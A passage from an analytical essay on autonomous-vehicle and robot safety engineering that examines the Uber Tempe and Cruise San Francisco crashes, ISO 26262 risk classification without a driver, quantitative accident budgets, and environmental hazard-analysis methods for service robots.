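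The model also puts the whole 5.6 seconds into one hazardous state, although the software was making choices throughout. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s². At the 9 m/s² that police found the car could manage on that road, it would have needed about 21 metres, not counting the time for the brakes to take hold. Stopping in time was therefore impossible under the limit Uber had chosen, though it might have been possible with full braking.

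Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² each second. So even if the software had braked as hard as it could from that moment, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² each second that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at around 25 mph.

No component failed in the ordinary sense. The driving software logged no sensor or system failures on the trip, and the NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. The software repeatedly misclassified the woman, but the NTSB regards such errors as normal in a system under development and therefore thinks Uber needed more layers of protection.

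### San Francisco, October 2023

After the second accident, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to look for technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator after redacting parts of Exponent's. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines into one.

The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would leave its lane in time, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 mph when she entered the crosswalk to about 13.5 mph when she left its lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan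 that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software soon stopped tracking her consistently, and 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, she entered its lane 6.5 metres ahead.

Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could still have stopped. Koopman, citing a calculation in Exponent's report, says that braking at that moment would have avoided her completely. Exponent's summary concludes more cautiously that the collision may not have been avoidable. A simple calculation supports Koopman, but only narrowly. From 18.4 mph, a car braking at 9 m/s² stops in about 3.8 metres, which leaves a third of a second for the software to react and the brakes to take hold, but the software actually took about half a second to send its braking command.

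The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving again.

In the analysis that Cruise commissioned, Exponent attributes the second movement mainly to the software's mistake about where the car had been hit. The software had an inaccurate record of the woman's position, so it classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it tried to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

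The car stopped dragging the woman because her body held it back. The software detected that one wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others and entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for when a malfunction has reduced the car's ability to drive. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The check for malfunctions limited her injuries, although the wheel was not faulty and the software still had not detected anyone under the car.

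Cruise's scheme of degraded states resembles the model of the fenced cart. Its five grades rank how well the car can still drive. In the first, the car needs servicing but can keep working. In the third, it can still pull over at the side of the road. In the fifth, it has lost its main driving functions and stops quickly in its lane. The grades don't account for where people are, and the car was not in any of them just before the crash.

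The three-state model fits the first impact, where the external transition is the Nissan throwing the pedestrian into the self-driving car's lane. The model can't describe what happened next, because the accident state is its last. But most of the dragging injuries were still preventable when the self-driving car first stopped. An analyst could add a hazardous state for a stopped car with a person underneath. The decision to pull over would then be an internal transition from that state to a second accident. A list of internal transitions that included only component failures would omit that decision.

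The Cruise accident is a less clear example than Tempe of an accident in which nothing failed. Exponent reviewed the car's work orders and found no hardware or software faults that had contributed to the accident. Koopman concludes that safety engineers have to account for functional insufficiencies, which are hazards that arise without a failure and are covered by ISO 21448. But a mislabelled map is an ordinary defect, and an engineer could fairly say that a collision detector has failed when it reports a side impact after a frontal one. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, and NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, attributes the recall to a software defect. According to Cruise, the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

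### When is stopping the wrong choice?

The robotaxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped condition that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Despite its name, this condition need not be the least risky option available. As Koopman points out, the industry document that defines the term, SAE J3016, only calls for a stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Under a 2018 Arizona executive order quoted by the NTSB, the trigger is a failure of the driving system and one example of the condition is a complete stop, which would suit the fenced cart.

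On a street, the designer also has to decide where the car should stop and whether it is safe to drive there. In the months before the San Francisco accident, Cruise cars had stopped and blocked traffic, and had got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects that criticism of these incidents encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Stopping in the lane can delay a fire engine, and pulling over can drag somebody along the road, so neither is the safe state in every situation. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. This would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that seems a minor drawback.

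Other drivers can also run into a car that stops. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Human drivers get hit from behind too, so the figure does not prove that the software stopped in the wrong places. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe one such crash. A Waymo test car signalled a right turn, stopped at a junction, then edged forward to give its sensors a better view of the crossing traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, moved forward and hit it.

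Uber's one-second delay came from a similar worry, that false alarms would lead to needless extreme manoeuvres. The trade-off is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that the obstacle is real, H the harm that braking at once would prevent if it is, and F the harm from a needless hard stop if it is not. Braking at once is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × F.

If a needless stop does on average one hundredth as much harm as braking would prevent, the car should brake whenever the probability that braking is needed exceeds about 1%. Real values are hard to estimate, and a needless stop does more harm when a lorry is close behind. Uber's rule imposed the same one-second delay regardless of the probability or the traffic behind. At 43 mph, the car covers about 19 metres in that second. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more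 than 25 mph.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

A more recent collision involved the same kind of external event as the one in Tempe. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March, and is preliminary.

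An analyst could easily foresee a child crossing away from a crosswalk near a school at half past eight, and could even count how often it happens. Whether a crossing ends in a collision depends partly on the speed the software chooses, as it did for the car with weakened brakes. The software may still have chosen a reasonable speed in this case, since a child can step out too close to the car for any reasonable speed to prevent a collision.

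### Could older methods have prevented these accidents?

A sceptic could say that the two earlier accidents were ordinary failures of design, testing and management, which need no new model of safety to explain them. The NTSB's findings on Tempe largely support this view. The NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traces to an inadequate safety culture.

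Plenty of evidence supports this view. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. The company had still cut the crew from two operators to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings that could have shown operators using phones. A HAZOP team could have found the gap in the software without any special theory of autonomy, by asking what would happen if somebody crossed outside a crosswalk.

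*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) applies two established methods to the crash. One is the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. The other is the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, which analysts use to look for weaknesses in how an organisation controls its risks. Analysts using either method examine decisions that people made long before the accident. Both methods suit Tempe well, since the gap in the software, the disabled Volvo brakes, the single operator and the lax supervision were separate weaknesses, all of which had to be present for the crash to happen.

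The sceptic can make a similar case about San Francisco. It would have been enough for an analyst to ask what happens if the car moves after a collision while somebody is underneath it, without imagining a Nissan throwing that person into the next lane. Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

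Established methods could probably have found both hazards, but only if analysts had applied them to the software's decision rules as well as to the vehicle's components. A failure mode analysis of the cameras, computers and brakes would not have revealed that the Uber software discarded an object's earlier positions or that the Cruise software moved the car after a side impact. After the accidents, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history and allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and Cruise changed the rules for when its cars would remain stationary.

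The Tempe crash supports the sceptic's case more strongly than the San Francisco one does. Uber also put back two conventional barriers, a second operator and Volvo's emergency braking, and either would have had a good chance of preventing the death without any improvement in the driving software. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. That is plausible, but robotaxi companies want to operate without safety drivers, which leaves the software to determine whether moving is safe.

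### What can't a few accidents prove?

Two accidents can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Investigators examined the Tempe and San Francisco accidents at length because someone died or was severely injured and because the companies were prominent. When a car avoids a collision by making a good decision, nobody writes a comparable report, so these cases can't establish whether automated decisions cause more harm than they prevent.

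The reports have limits. Appicharla warns that an analyst depends on what the investigators could obtain, and that people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate what others could have foreseen. The second warning applies to the claim that a HAZOP team would have found the hazards, since the right question is easy to pick afterwards. Exponent had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of Cruise's software, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

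Larger data sets avoid some of these problems. Banerjee and colleagues analysed reports that 12 manufacturers filed in California on tests between 2014 and 2016. The reports cover 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the test driver. They attribute 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception and decisions. The rest include ordinary faults, such as a Nissan software module that froze.

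This is better evidence than two famous crashes that decisions and perception cause many of the problems, but the percentage is uncertain because it comes from automated analysis of short log entries, whose format and detail varied between companies. The sample is also skewed, since Bosch and Mercedes-Benz reported 3,427 of the disengagements, or 64%, but drove less than half a percent of the miles. Waymo drove 95% of the miles and reported about 9% of the disengagements. The result may therefore mostly reflect early prototypes from two companies.

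## How is risk classified when there is no driver?

Carmakers use the ISO 26262 standard to decide how rigorously to develop each electronic function that could hurt somebody. Analysts rate every danger on three scales, one of which measures how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. In an ordinary car, that rating depends mostly on the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so analysts have to decide what, if anything, takes the driver's place in the rating.

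### From a malfunction to an integrity level

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, but not how well those systems perform when they work as designed. The current edition is the second, from December 2018.

Engineers first define the system under analysis, then list its possible malfunctions and the hazard that each would cause. Next they pair each hazard with an operating situation, because a loss of braking matters much more near a pedestrian than in an empty car park. The standard's name for such a pair is a hazardous event. The analysts rate each event on the three scales, which Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, reproduces:

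| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain |
| Exposure | E0: the situation is incredible | E4: the situation has a high probability |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |

The three classes together determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for cases where no class is zero, which is to add the three class numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total means "QM", for quality management, and ordinary good development practice is enough. The analysts then write a safety goal for each event that has an ASIL, and the goal takes on that level.

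*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with this analysis, includes a case in which a car is slowing down at 40 km/h as it approaches a junction and a vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts rated the event S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. They chose C1 because the driver has a realistic chance of avoiding the collision. The language model chose C3, which gives ASIL D. *SAFARI* counts this as an error, but C3 would be a reasonable rating for a car with no driver and nothing else to intervene.

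### What replaces the driver's reactions?

The simplest answer is to rate everything C3. Analysts at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute, did this for highly automated vehicles that might not have a steering wheel. It is cautious but expensive, because more combinations of severity and exposure then need an ASIL. Leaving out the zero classes, nine of the twelve combinations need no ASIL at C1, but only three need none at C3. Shastry objects that designers would over-design the vehicle.

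*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much risk classification depends on the driver. If a lane-keeping assistant suddenly steers hard, the driver cannot control the car, so engineers limit the assistant's steering force and develop the limiter to ASIL D. The limiter is simple because it does not need to perceive anything. If the car drifts gently out of the lane, the driver can correct it, so the cameras and software that find the lane usually need only QM. Without a driver, the cameras and software have to meet much stricter requirements.

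But other people can still react when there is no driver. The definition of controllability that Shastry gives refers to the "persons involved", including pedestrians. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) analyses a vehicle that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. With nobody aboard, controllability depended on the surrounding traffic. Limiting the steering angle meant the vehicle would enter the next lane more slowly, giving other drivers more time to react. The goal of staying on the hard shoulder then dropped from ASIL D to B, but the steering limit itself was rated ASIL D.

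Stolte and colleagues rated the detection of obstacles, including people, as only QM, because people could generally get out of the way of such a slow vehicle. That assumption is plausible for a road worker who sees the vehicle coming, but less so for somebody lying injured on the hard shoulder.

Others want to rate the vehicle's own ability to respond. Shastry replaces controllability with a "risk mitigation factor", based on what the vehicle can do to reach a safe state and how quickly it has to do it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard's controllability scale but separately assesses how reliably a fallback system can take over, from T0 to T3, and how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle, from P0 to P3. The fallback class sets the starting value, and P2 adds one and P3 adds two, up to a maximum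 of C3. A vehicle that has a fairly reliable fallback (T1) but sometimes confuses cyclists (P2) therefore gets C2.

Shinde and colleagues forbid analysts from counting the same fallback twice. Suppose a backup braking system lowers an event from C3 to C1, and so from ASIL D to B. If the company then cites the same backup to satisfy ASIL B, it has used one device both to reduce the requirement and to meet it. Shinde and colleagues also require evidence that the fallback works where the vehicle drives, since a plan to stop on the hard shoulder fails if the shoulder is blocked.

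### Exposure is no longer a given

Shastry considers severity and exposure still applicable without a driver, and Shinde and colleagues leave exposure as it is. However, Warg and colleagues argue that exposure depends on the driving system itself, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes the same argument. This is hard to reconcile with how Shastry and Shinde and colleagues treat exposure.

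If a robotaxi avoids streets near schools, an event there might fall from E4 to E3, and so from ASIL D to C. If an update then sends the robotaxi down those streets to save time, the old rating is too low, although no component has changed. The exposure classes are also too broad to reflect some important changes. The delivery robot's accident rate nearly doubled when its share of time in the busy corridor rose from 30% to 60%, but an analyst would probably consider both shares high probability and assign E4 to each.

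Warg and colleagues add that one exposure class has to cover every time and place. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run across some streets much more often than others. A vehicle that can detect its location and the weather could use more precise figures than an analyst can write into a table years earlier. Analysts can assume the worst case, but this can make the vehicle needlessly expensive. They can also divide the situation into smaller ones, but this makes the list longer.

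### An automated depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies the standard to a system that moves delivery vans between a depot's washing, charging and loading areas. Sensors around the depot track vehicles and people. A central computer predicts their movements and sends each van a path ten times a second. The vans also have their own obstacle detection and emergency braking, and staff can stop the vans with a button.

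The analysis combines each function with four guide words: "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". This produces eight hazards, all of which end in a collision with a pedestrian. A van can lose its obstacle detection or its brakes, or accelerate when it shouldn't. Its radio link can fail completely or intermittently. The depot's sensors can fail, the central computer can make a faulty prediction and send a wrong path, and the emergency stop can be unavailable.

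Pandey and colleagues distinguish a low speed, below 10 mph, from a high speed of 10 to 25 mph, at which a collision could be fatal. They also distinguish areas with restricted access from areas where people can walk freely. They publish ratings for three of the four combinations:

| Safety goal | Low speed, restricted | High speed, restricted | High speed, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles and avoids collisions | QM | QM | B |
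| Brakes stop the van despite a single fault | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| Radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

Many depots would probably want the missing combination, slow vans among people who can walk anywhere. Still, the table is of practical use to a company because it shows that slow vans in restricted areas are the place to start. This is close to the fenced cart, and it works for the same reason.

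Some of the ratings are hard to check because Pandey and colleagues don't publish the three classes behind each one. They explain the C ratings by S3 severity, high exposure and low controllability, but the highest class on all three scales would give D, so at least one class must be lower. They rate the safety goals for the vans' obstacle detection and brakes only B because emergency braking makes the situation partly controllable. But the hazards behind those goals are the loss of the detection that triggers emergency braking and the loss of the brakes themselves, so emergency braking wouldn't work in either case. If counting on it lowered each rating by one level, both goals should be C.

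Pandey and colleagues also make an arithmetic error. A van stops if it receives nothing from the central computer for three seconds. At 15 mph it travels about 20 metres in that time, but they calculate 10 metres, which is the range of its own sensors.

The analysis covers failures of equipment and communication fairly well but includes little about decisions. The faulty prediction comes closest, and none of the six goals deals directly with prediction or planning. The central computer is supposed to plan safe manoeuvres for all the vans, yet none of the hazards is a bad plan made while everything works. For example, the computer could route vans past the loading dock during a shift change or park one across a fire exit. The speed limit and restricted access reduce the harm from many bad plans, which is another good reason to start with them.

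### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 deals with some of what ISO 26262 leaves out. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. Under ISO 26262, analysts consider potholes only if the system description already includes a requirement about them, such as slowing down on bad roads. Without that requirement, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned. Under ISO 21448, analysts look for such missing requirements.

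*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains the standard's two main concepts. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a technical limitation, and a triggering condition is the circumstance in which it leads to hazardous behaviour. In Tempe, the insufficiency was that Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions, and the triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Engineers search for such combinations repeatedly, before and after release, to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios.

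Decision-making software is therefore within the scope of ISO 21448, but several problems remain. The vehicle's decisions still partly determine how often a triggering condition occurs. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous vehicle also has to keep itself inside its operational design domain, a task that older safety practice often left to a driver or pilot.

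Several current standards for road vehicles bear on decisions:

| Standard | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, December 2018 | Malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Inadequate specification and performance, including of decision software |
| IEEE 2846 | 2022 | Assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do, for use in decision-making models |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Reached publication stage in 2025 | Design, testing and monitoring of automated driving systems |

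The third edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, was still a working draft in March 2026. The safety company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that it would be released in 2027 at the earliest. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, provides guidance for vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. ISO registered a project for a new edition of ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025.

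Hospital robots and warehouse carts come under separate standards for robots and industrial trucks, and none of these ISO standards applies to them. Ertle found in 2013 that the relevant standards ignored object interaction hazards, but that may have changed since.

### A budget of accidents

Under ISO 26262, a company can reduce the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level without adding up the risks. The standard also does not state how much risk is acceptable, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes. Warg and colleagues propose starting with that figure. Their quantitative risk norm sets a budget for how often each class of consequence may occur, from frightening near misses to deaths.

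Engineers divide all possible incidents into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out. For each type, they estimate what share of incidents leads to each consequence and set a maximum frequency. The budget holds if, for every consequence class j,

Σ f_k × p_jk < L_j, summed over all incident types k,

where f_k is the allowed frequency of incident type k, p_jk is the share of those incidents with consequence j, and L_j is the limit for that consequence.

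Here is a small budget for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, per billion hours of driving. For impacts below 10 km/h, it uses an illustrative split from Warg and colleagues of 70% light and 30% more serious injuries. For impacts between 10 and 70 km/h, the assumed split is 30% light injuries, 65% serious injuries and 5% deaths. The frequencies and limits are also invented.

| Impact speed | Allowed collisions | Light injuries | Serious injuries | Deaths |
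|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 200 | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 to 70 km/h | 60 | 18 | 39 | 3 |
| Total | 260 | 158 | 99 | 3 |
| Limit | | 400 | 100 | 5 |

The total is just within the budget. If the engineers find that they can only keep the faster collisions to 80, serious injuries rise to 112 and exceed the limit. They could compensate by reducing the slower collisions to 150, which brings the total down to 97. Each row becomes a safety goal, such as keeping collisions below 10 km/h under 200 per billion hours. Engineers can choose how to meet it, for example by giving the vehicle better sensors or by having it drive more slowly or avoid crowded streets. The vehicle's own decisions can therefore help meet the goal, and engineers don't have to anticipate them in a fixed exposure class.

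Warg and colleagues note the ethical danger that a budget could meet its limit on deaths while allocating all of them to children. The budget would need further rules to prevent this.

They also claim that the list of safety goals is complete, because every possible incident belongs to some type. This is true by construction, but the types may still not be useful. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco started from a standstill with the pedestrian already underneath, and dragged her. A classification by impact speed alone would group this with the mildest collisions, although her injuries were severe. To give it a separate type, the engineers would have had to foresee that a car might move off with somebody under it.

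### Can anyone show such low frequencies in advance?

Deaths and serious injuries are so rare per hour of driving that a test fleet can hardly measure their rates. If no event occurs in n hours, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing fewer than 100 serious injuries per billion hours would therefore take 30 million hours without one, or six years for a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 5,000 hours a year. Showing that deaths are below the limit of five per billion hours would take the same fleet 600 million hours without a death, or 120 years. A major software update could also make much of the earlier evidence irrelevant.

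Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap" in their account of how BMW developed and released a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They try to escape it by measuring parts of the system separately. In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same encounter is about 0.000011. Testing the whole system as a black box would take around 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so knowing the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

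The saving depends heavily on the sensors being independent. If rain and glare together blind two of them at once in one encounter out of 90,000, the failure probability doubles, and a test of 1,000 encounters has only about a 1% chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues state that their first analysis assumes independence, and their full method includes a separate study of dependent performance. Voting between sensors would also have helped little in Tempe, where the software detected the woman but mispredicted her path.

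So the objection is strong against testing whole vehicles, but weaker against combining component tests with a model of how the components interact. That model has to include the vehicle's decisions. This is easier for BMW's system than for a robotaxi, because a car following its lane in a traffic jam has few choices to make, and the system prompts a human driver to take over when the jam clears.

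The objection applies to integrity levels too. An ASIL D rating commits developers to a demanding process but doesn't show how often a function will fail. The levels rely on process partly because, as Werling and colleagues note, there is no widely accepted statistical way to demonstrate software reliability. Warg and colleagues would keep such processes as evidence within the budget. They would also use the budget to catch cases where thousands of software elements can each satisfy ASIL A while their combined risk is much higher than anyone intended.

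Some limits in the budget are much easier to test early. If the norm allows one frightening near miss per 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours without one are enough to test that limit, and ten test cars could drive that many hours in a few weeks. However, near misses are only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car that keeps a comfortable distance from everyone it detects can still hit someone it fails to detect. BMW's approach therefore includes monitoring after release, which can lead the company to switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

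## How can analysts find hazards that come from surroundings and decisions?

Integrity levels and accident budgets only help with hazards that somebody has thought of. Analysts usually draw up the list of hazards by taking each part or function of a machine and asking how it could go wrong. In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory tried this on the design of a robot waiter, which would take orders and carry drinks from a bar to customers. They originally wanted to find hazards that could be added to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots that was then in preparation.

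Over six sessions between April and June, the team broke the waiter's job into tasks such as "pick up drink" and applied six guide words to them: "omission", "commission", "early", "late", "coarse" and "subtle". The guide words come from SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software. "Coarse" means an obviously wrong value, and "subtle" means a wrong value that looks plausible. The sessions produced useful requirements, such as proximity sensors to keep the arm from hitting the table.

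But the team kept getting stuck on questions about the room. If the robot crosses it too fast, it might knock over a chair or run into a child, and nobody could judge how serious the fault was without knowing which. The guide words didn't help the team think of the child, because they brought up only the outside things in the job description, such as customers and cups. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that such guide words look so complete that a manufacturer could wrongly believe its hazard assessment was finished.

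### Non-mission interactions

Dogramadzi and colleagues had been missing what they call non-mission interactions, which are encounters unrelated to the robot's task. A robot waiter's mission is to serve customers, but it also has to get past guide dogs and puddles without hurting anybody. They suspect that handling such encounters could make up the great majority of what a robot has to be able to do.

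They also use the idea to separate automatic machines from autonomous ones. A driverless railway is automatic, because its designers keep almost everything except trains off the track and people supervise the rest. An autonomous robot has neither restricted surroundings nor human supervision. The fenced cart is also automatic by this measure.

Whether an encounter counts as part of the mission depends partly on how the designers write the specification. If they include "avoid customers' dogs", the dog becomes part of the mission. Analysts need to consider the dog either way, so the distinction is useful mainly for explaining why they forget it. Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same omission in a published analysis of a robotic walking aid that drives itself across a room to a seated user. The analysis listed no hazards from anything else in the room.

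### Surveying the surroundings

The team's remedy is Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, in which analysts go through the robot's surroundings before they consider its internal failures. A list of everything a robot might meet would never end. The analysts therefore work through abstract categories meant to cover anything that its sensors could perceive, and supply the examples themselves:

| Group | Guide words | Examples from a care home |
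|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas, surfaces and features; ambient conditions; other | Corridor, polished tiles, full-height mirror, leaking gas |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface and volumetric | Lamp, edge of a staircase, spilt beads, trolley |
| Agents | Automatic systems, autonomous systems, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, guide dog, child playing with the robot |

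Analysts can argue that these categories are complete because everything around the robot is either background or an object, every object either moves with a purpose or doesn't, and every shape is roughly a point, a line, a surface or a volume. They divide volumetric obstacles further into those that nobody can move, those that the robot or somebody else could push, and those that move without a purpose, such as a rolling ball.

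For each item, the analysts fill in a worksheet row with the normal interaction, how it could fail, what would happen then and what could prevent it. One row concerns a wheeled guide robot and a staircase. The robot can't climb stairs, so it should normally treat them as a wall. If it fails to notice them, it could fall and hit somebody. The worksheet sorts countermeasures as robot standards do, into inherent measures (a gate at the stairs), safeguards (a sensor pointing at the floor) and instructions (telling users that the robot can't climb).

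### The trials of 2011 and 2012

Dogramadzi and colleagues first let other people try the method at a workshop in September 2011. A group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They noted that it could slip on liquid or broken glass and fall, or topple at a doorstep and hit people. They needed help from the method's inventors to complete the survey and ignored the worksheet column for failure details.

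In another session, participants considered a robot that searches a burning, collapsed building for survivors. One hazard was that it could drive over an edge and injure people below. Proposed countermeasures included scanning the terrain, putting hooks on the robot's back to catch the edge, and giving it a long body with its weight in the middle. Participants reported that the method made them think of issues they might otherwise have missed. However, none of the researchers knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the hazards they identified.

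The longest trial was a master's project in 2012 on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student listed features of the robot's surroundings, including salty sea air, recently mopped floors and exotic pets. The list came from brainstorming, not from a visit to a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues concede that a domain expert might challenge some of the assumptions in the worksheets.

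These trials show that beginners can use the method and that it directs their attention to the surroundings, but not that it works better than telling a team without guide words to think about the surroundings. To find out, somebody would have to give comparable teams the same robot and the same amount of time, and give guide words to only some of them. The researchers also kept the trials partial on purpose, because they wanted to try several applications quickly before completing one.

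### Can a set of categories be complete?

One of the inventors later revisited the guide words, the weakest part of the method. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) acknowledge that the original guide words are informal and lack "any objective proof of completeness". The team had chosen the categories mainly with vision in mind.

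The gap matters to them because British law requires companies to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but it must show this objectively, without relying on the good character or skill of its own analysts. A classification that provably covers every kind of thing would help it do so.

Harper and Caleb-Solly therefore want to rebuild the guide words on a formal ontology, a classification with strict logical definitions. Its categories should cover everything and never overlap. They reviewed four main candidates, found none with all the properties they wanted, and chose to modify the Unified Foundational Ontology. One planned addition is boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road. A robot can drive across such a line without touching anything, but people on the other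 side expect it not to.

They expect the most general layer to be complete, but they expect gaps to appear once analysts apply it to a particular domain. For example, even a finite set of bends, junctions and straight sections can make endless different roads. They argue that analysts would at least know where the gaps are.

A logically complete set of categories would probably strengthen a company's legal case more than its hazard list. Completeness is easy to achieve, since "dogs and everything else" also covers the whole world. A category helps only if it makes somebody think of the right example. An analyst could work carefully through "linear obstacles" and still not think of the lead between a blind person and a guide dog. Trials are needed to find out whether the new categories prompt people better. By 2021, the further trials were workshops, mostly with academics and students, whose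 comments were generally positive.

The survey is also useful without a proof, because each hazard in it can become at least one test scenario. Harper and Caleb-Solly describe systematically surveying a driverless vehicle's route and turning the results into simulator tests.

### When the danger lies between two objects

The Bristol method examines encounters between a robot and something in its surroundings. Ertle's object interaction hazards, such as plastic on a hot cooking plate, arise when the robot brings two objects together.

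Ertle finds the category by elimination. The source of harm, the trigger and the target can each be a robot, a human or an object, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Leaving out the nine in which the robot is the target and the eight others in which no robot takes part leaves ten, and treating people and objects as one class of target reduces them to five:

| Source of harm | Trigger | Example |
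|---|---|---|
| Robot | Robot | The arm moves in the wrong direction and hits somebody |
| Robot | Human | Somebody showers a robot that is cleaning the bathroom and gets an electric shock |
| Robot | Object | A falling object hits the robot and makes it malfunction |
| Human | Robot | A robot crossing guard waves people across in front of a car |
| Object | Robot | A robot puts something flammable on a hot stove |

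Object interaction hazards belong in the last row, where even a light, weak robot can start a fire.

Two more of Ertle's examples involve electricity. In one, a robot waters a plant without noticing that a power plug has fallen into the pot. In the other, it picks up a hairdryer left beside a full basin. The hairdryer fits the scheme awkwardly because Ertle counts anything the robot holds as part of the robot, so the robot becomes the source of harm once it picks up the hairdryer. Considering the hairdryer and the water together matters more than how the source is labelled.

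Counting held objects as part of the robot also makes the robot's designers responsible for them. Ertle finds it harder to say when this responsibility ends. For a knife, it might end when the robot closes the cutlery drawer, but a used candle still contains hot wax after the robot puts it down. An analysis that stops when the robot lets go of an object would therefore miss some of the harm.

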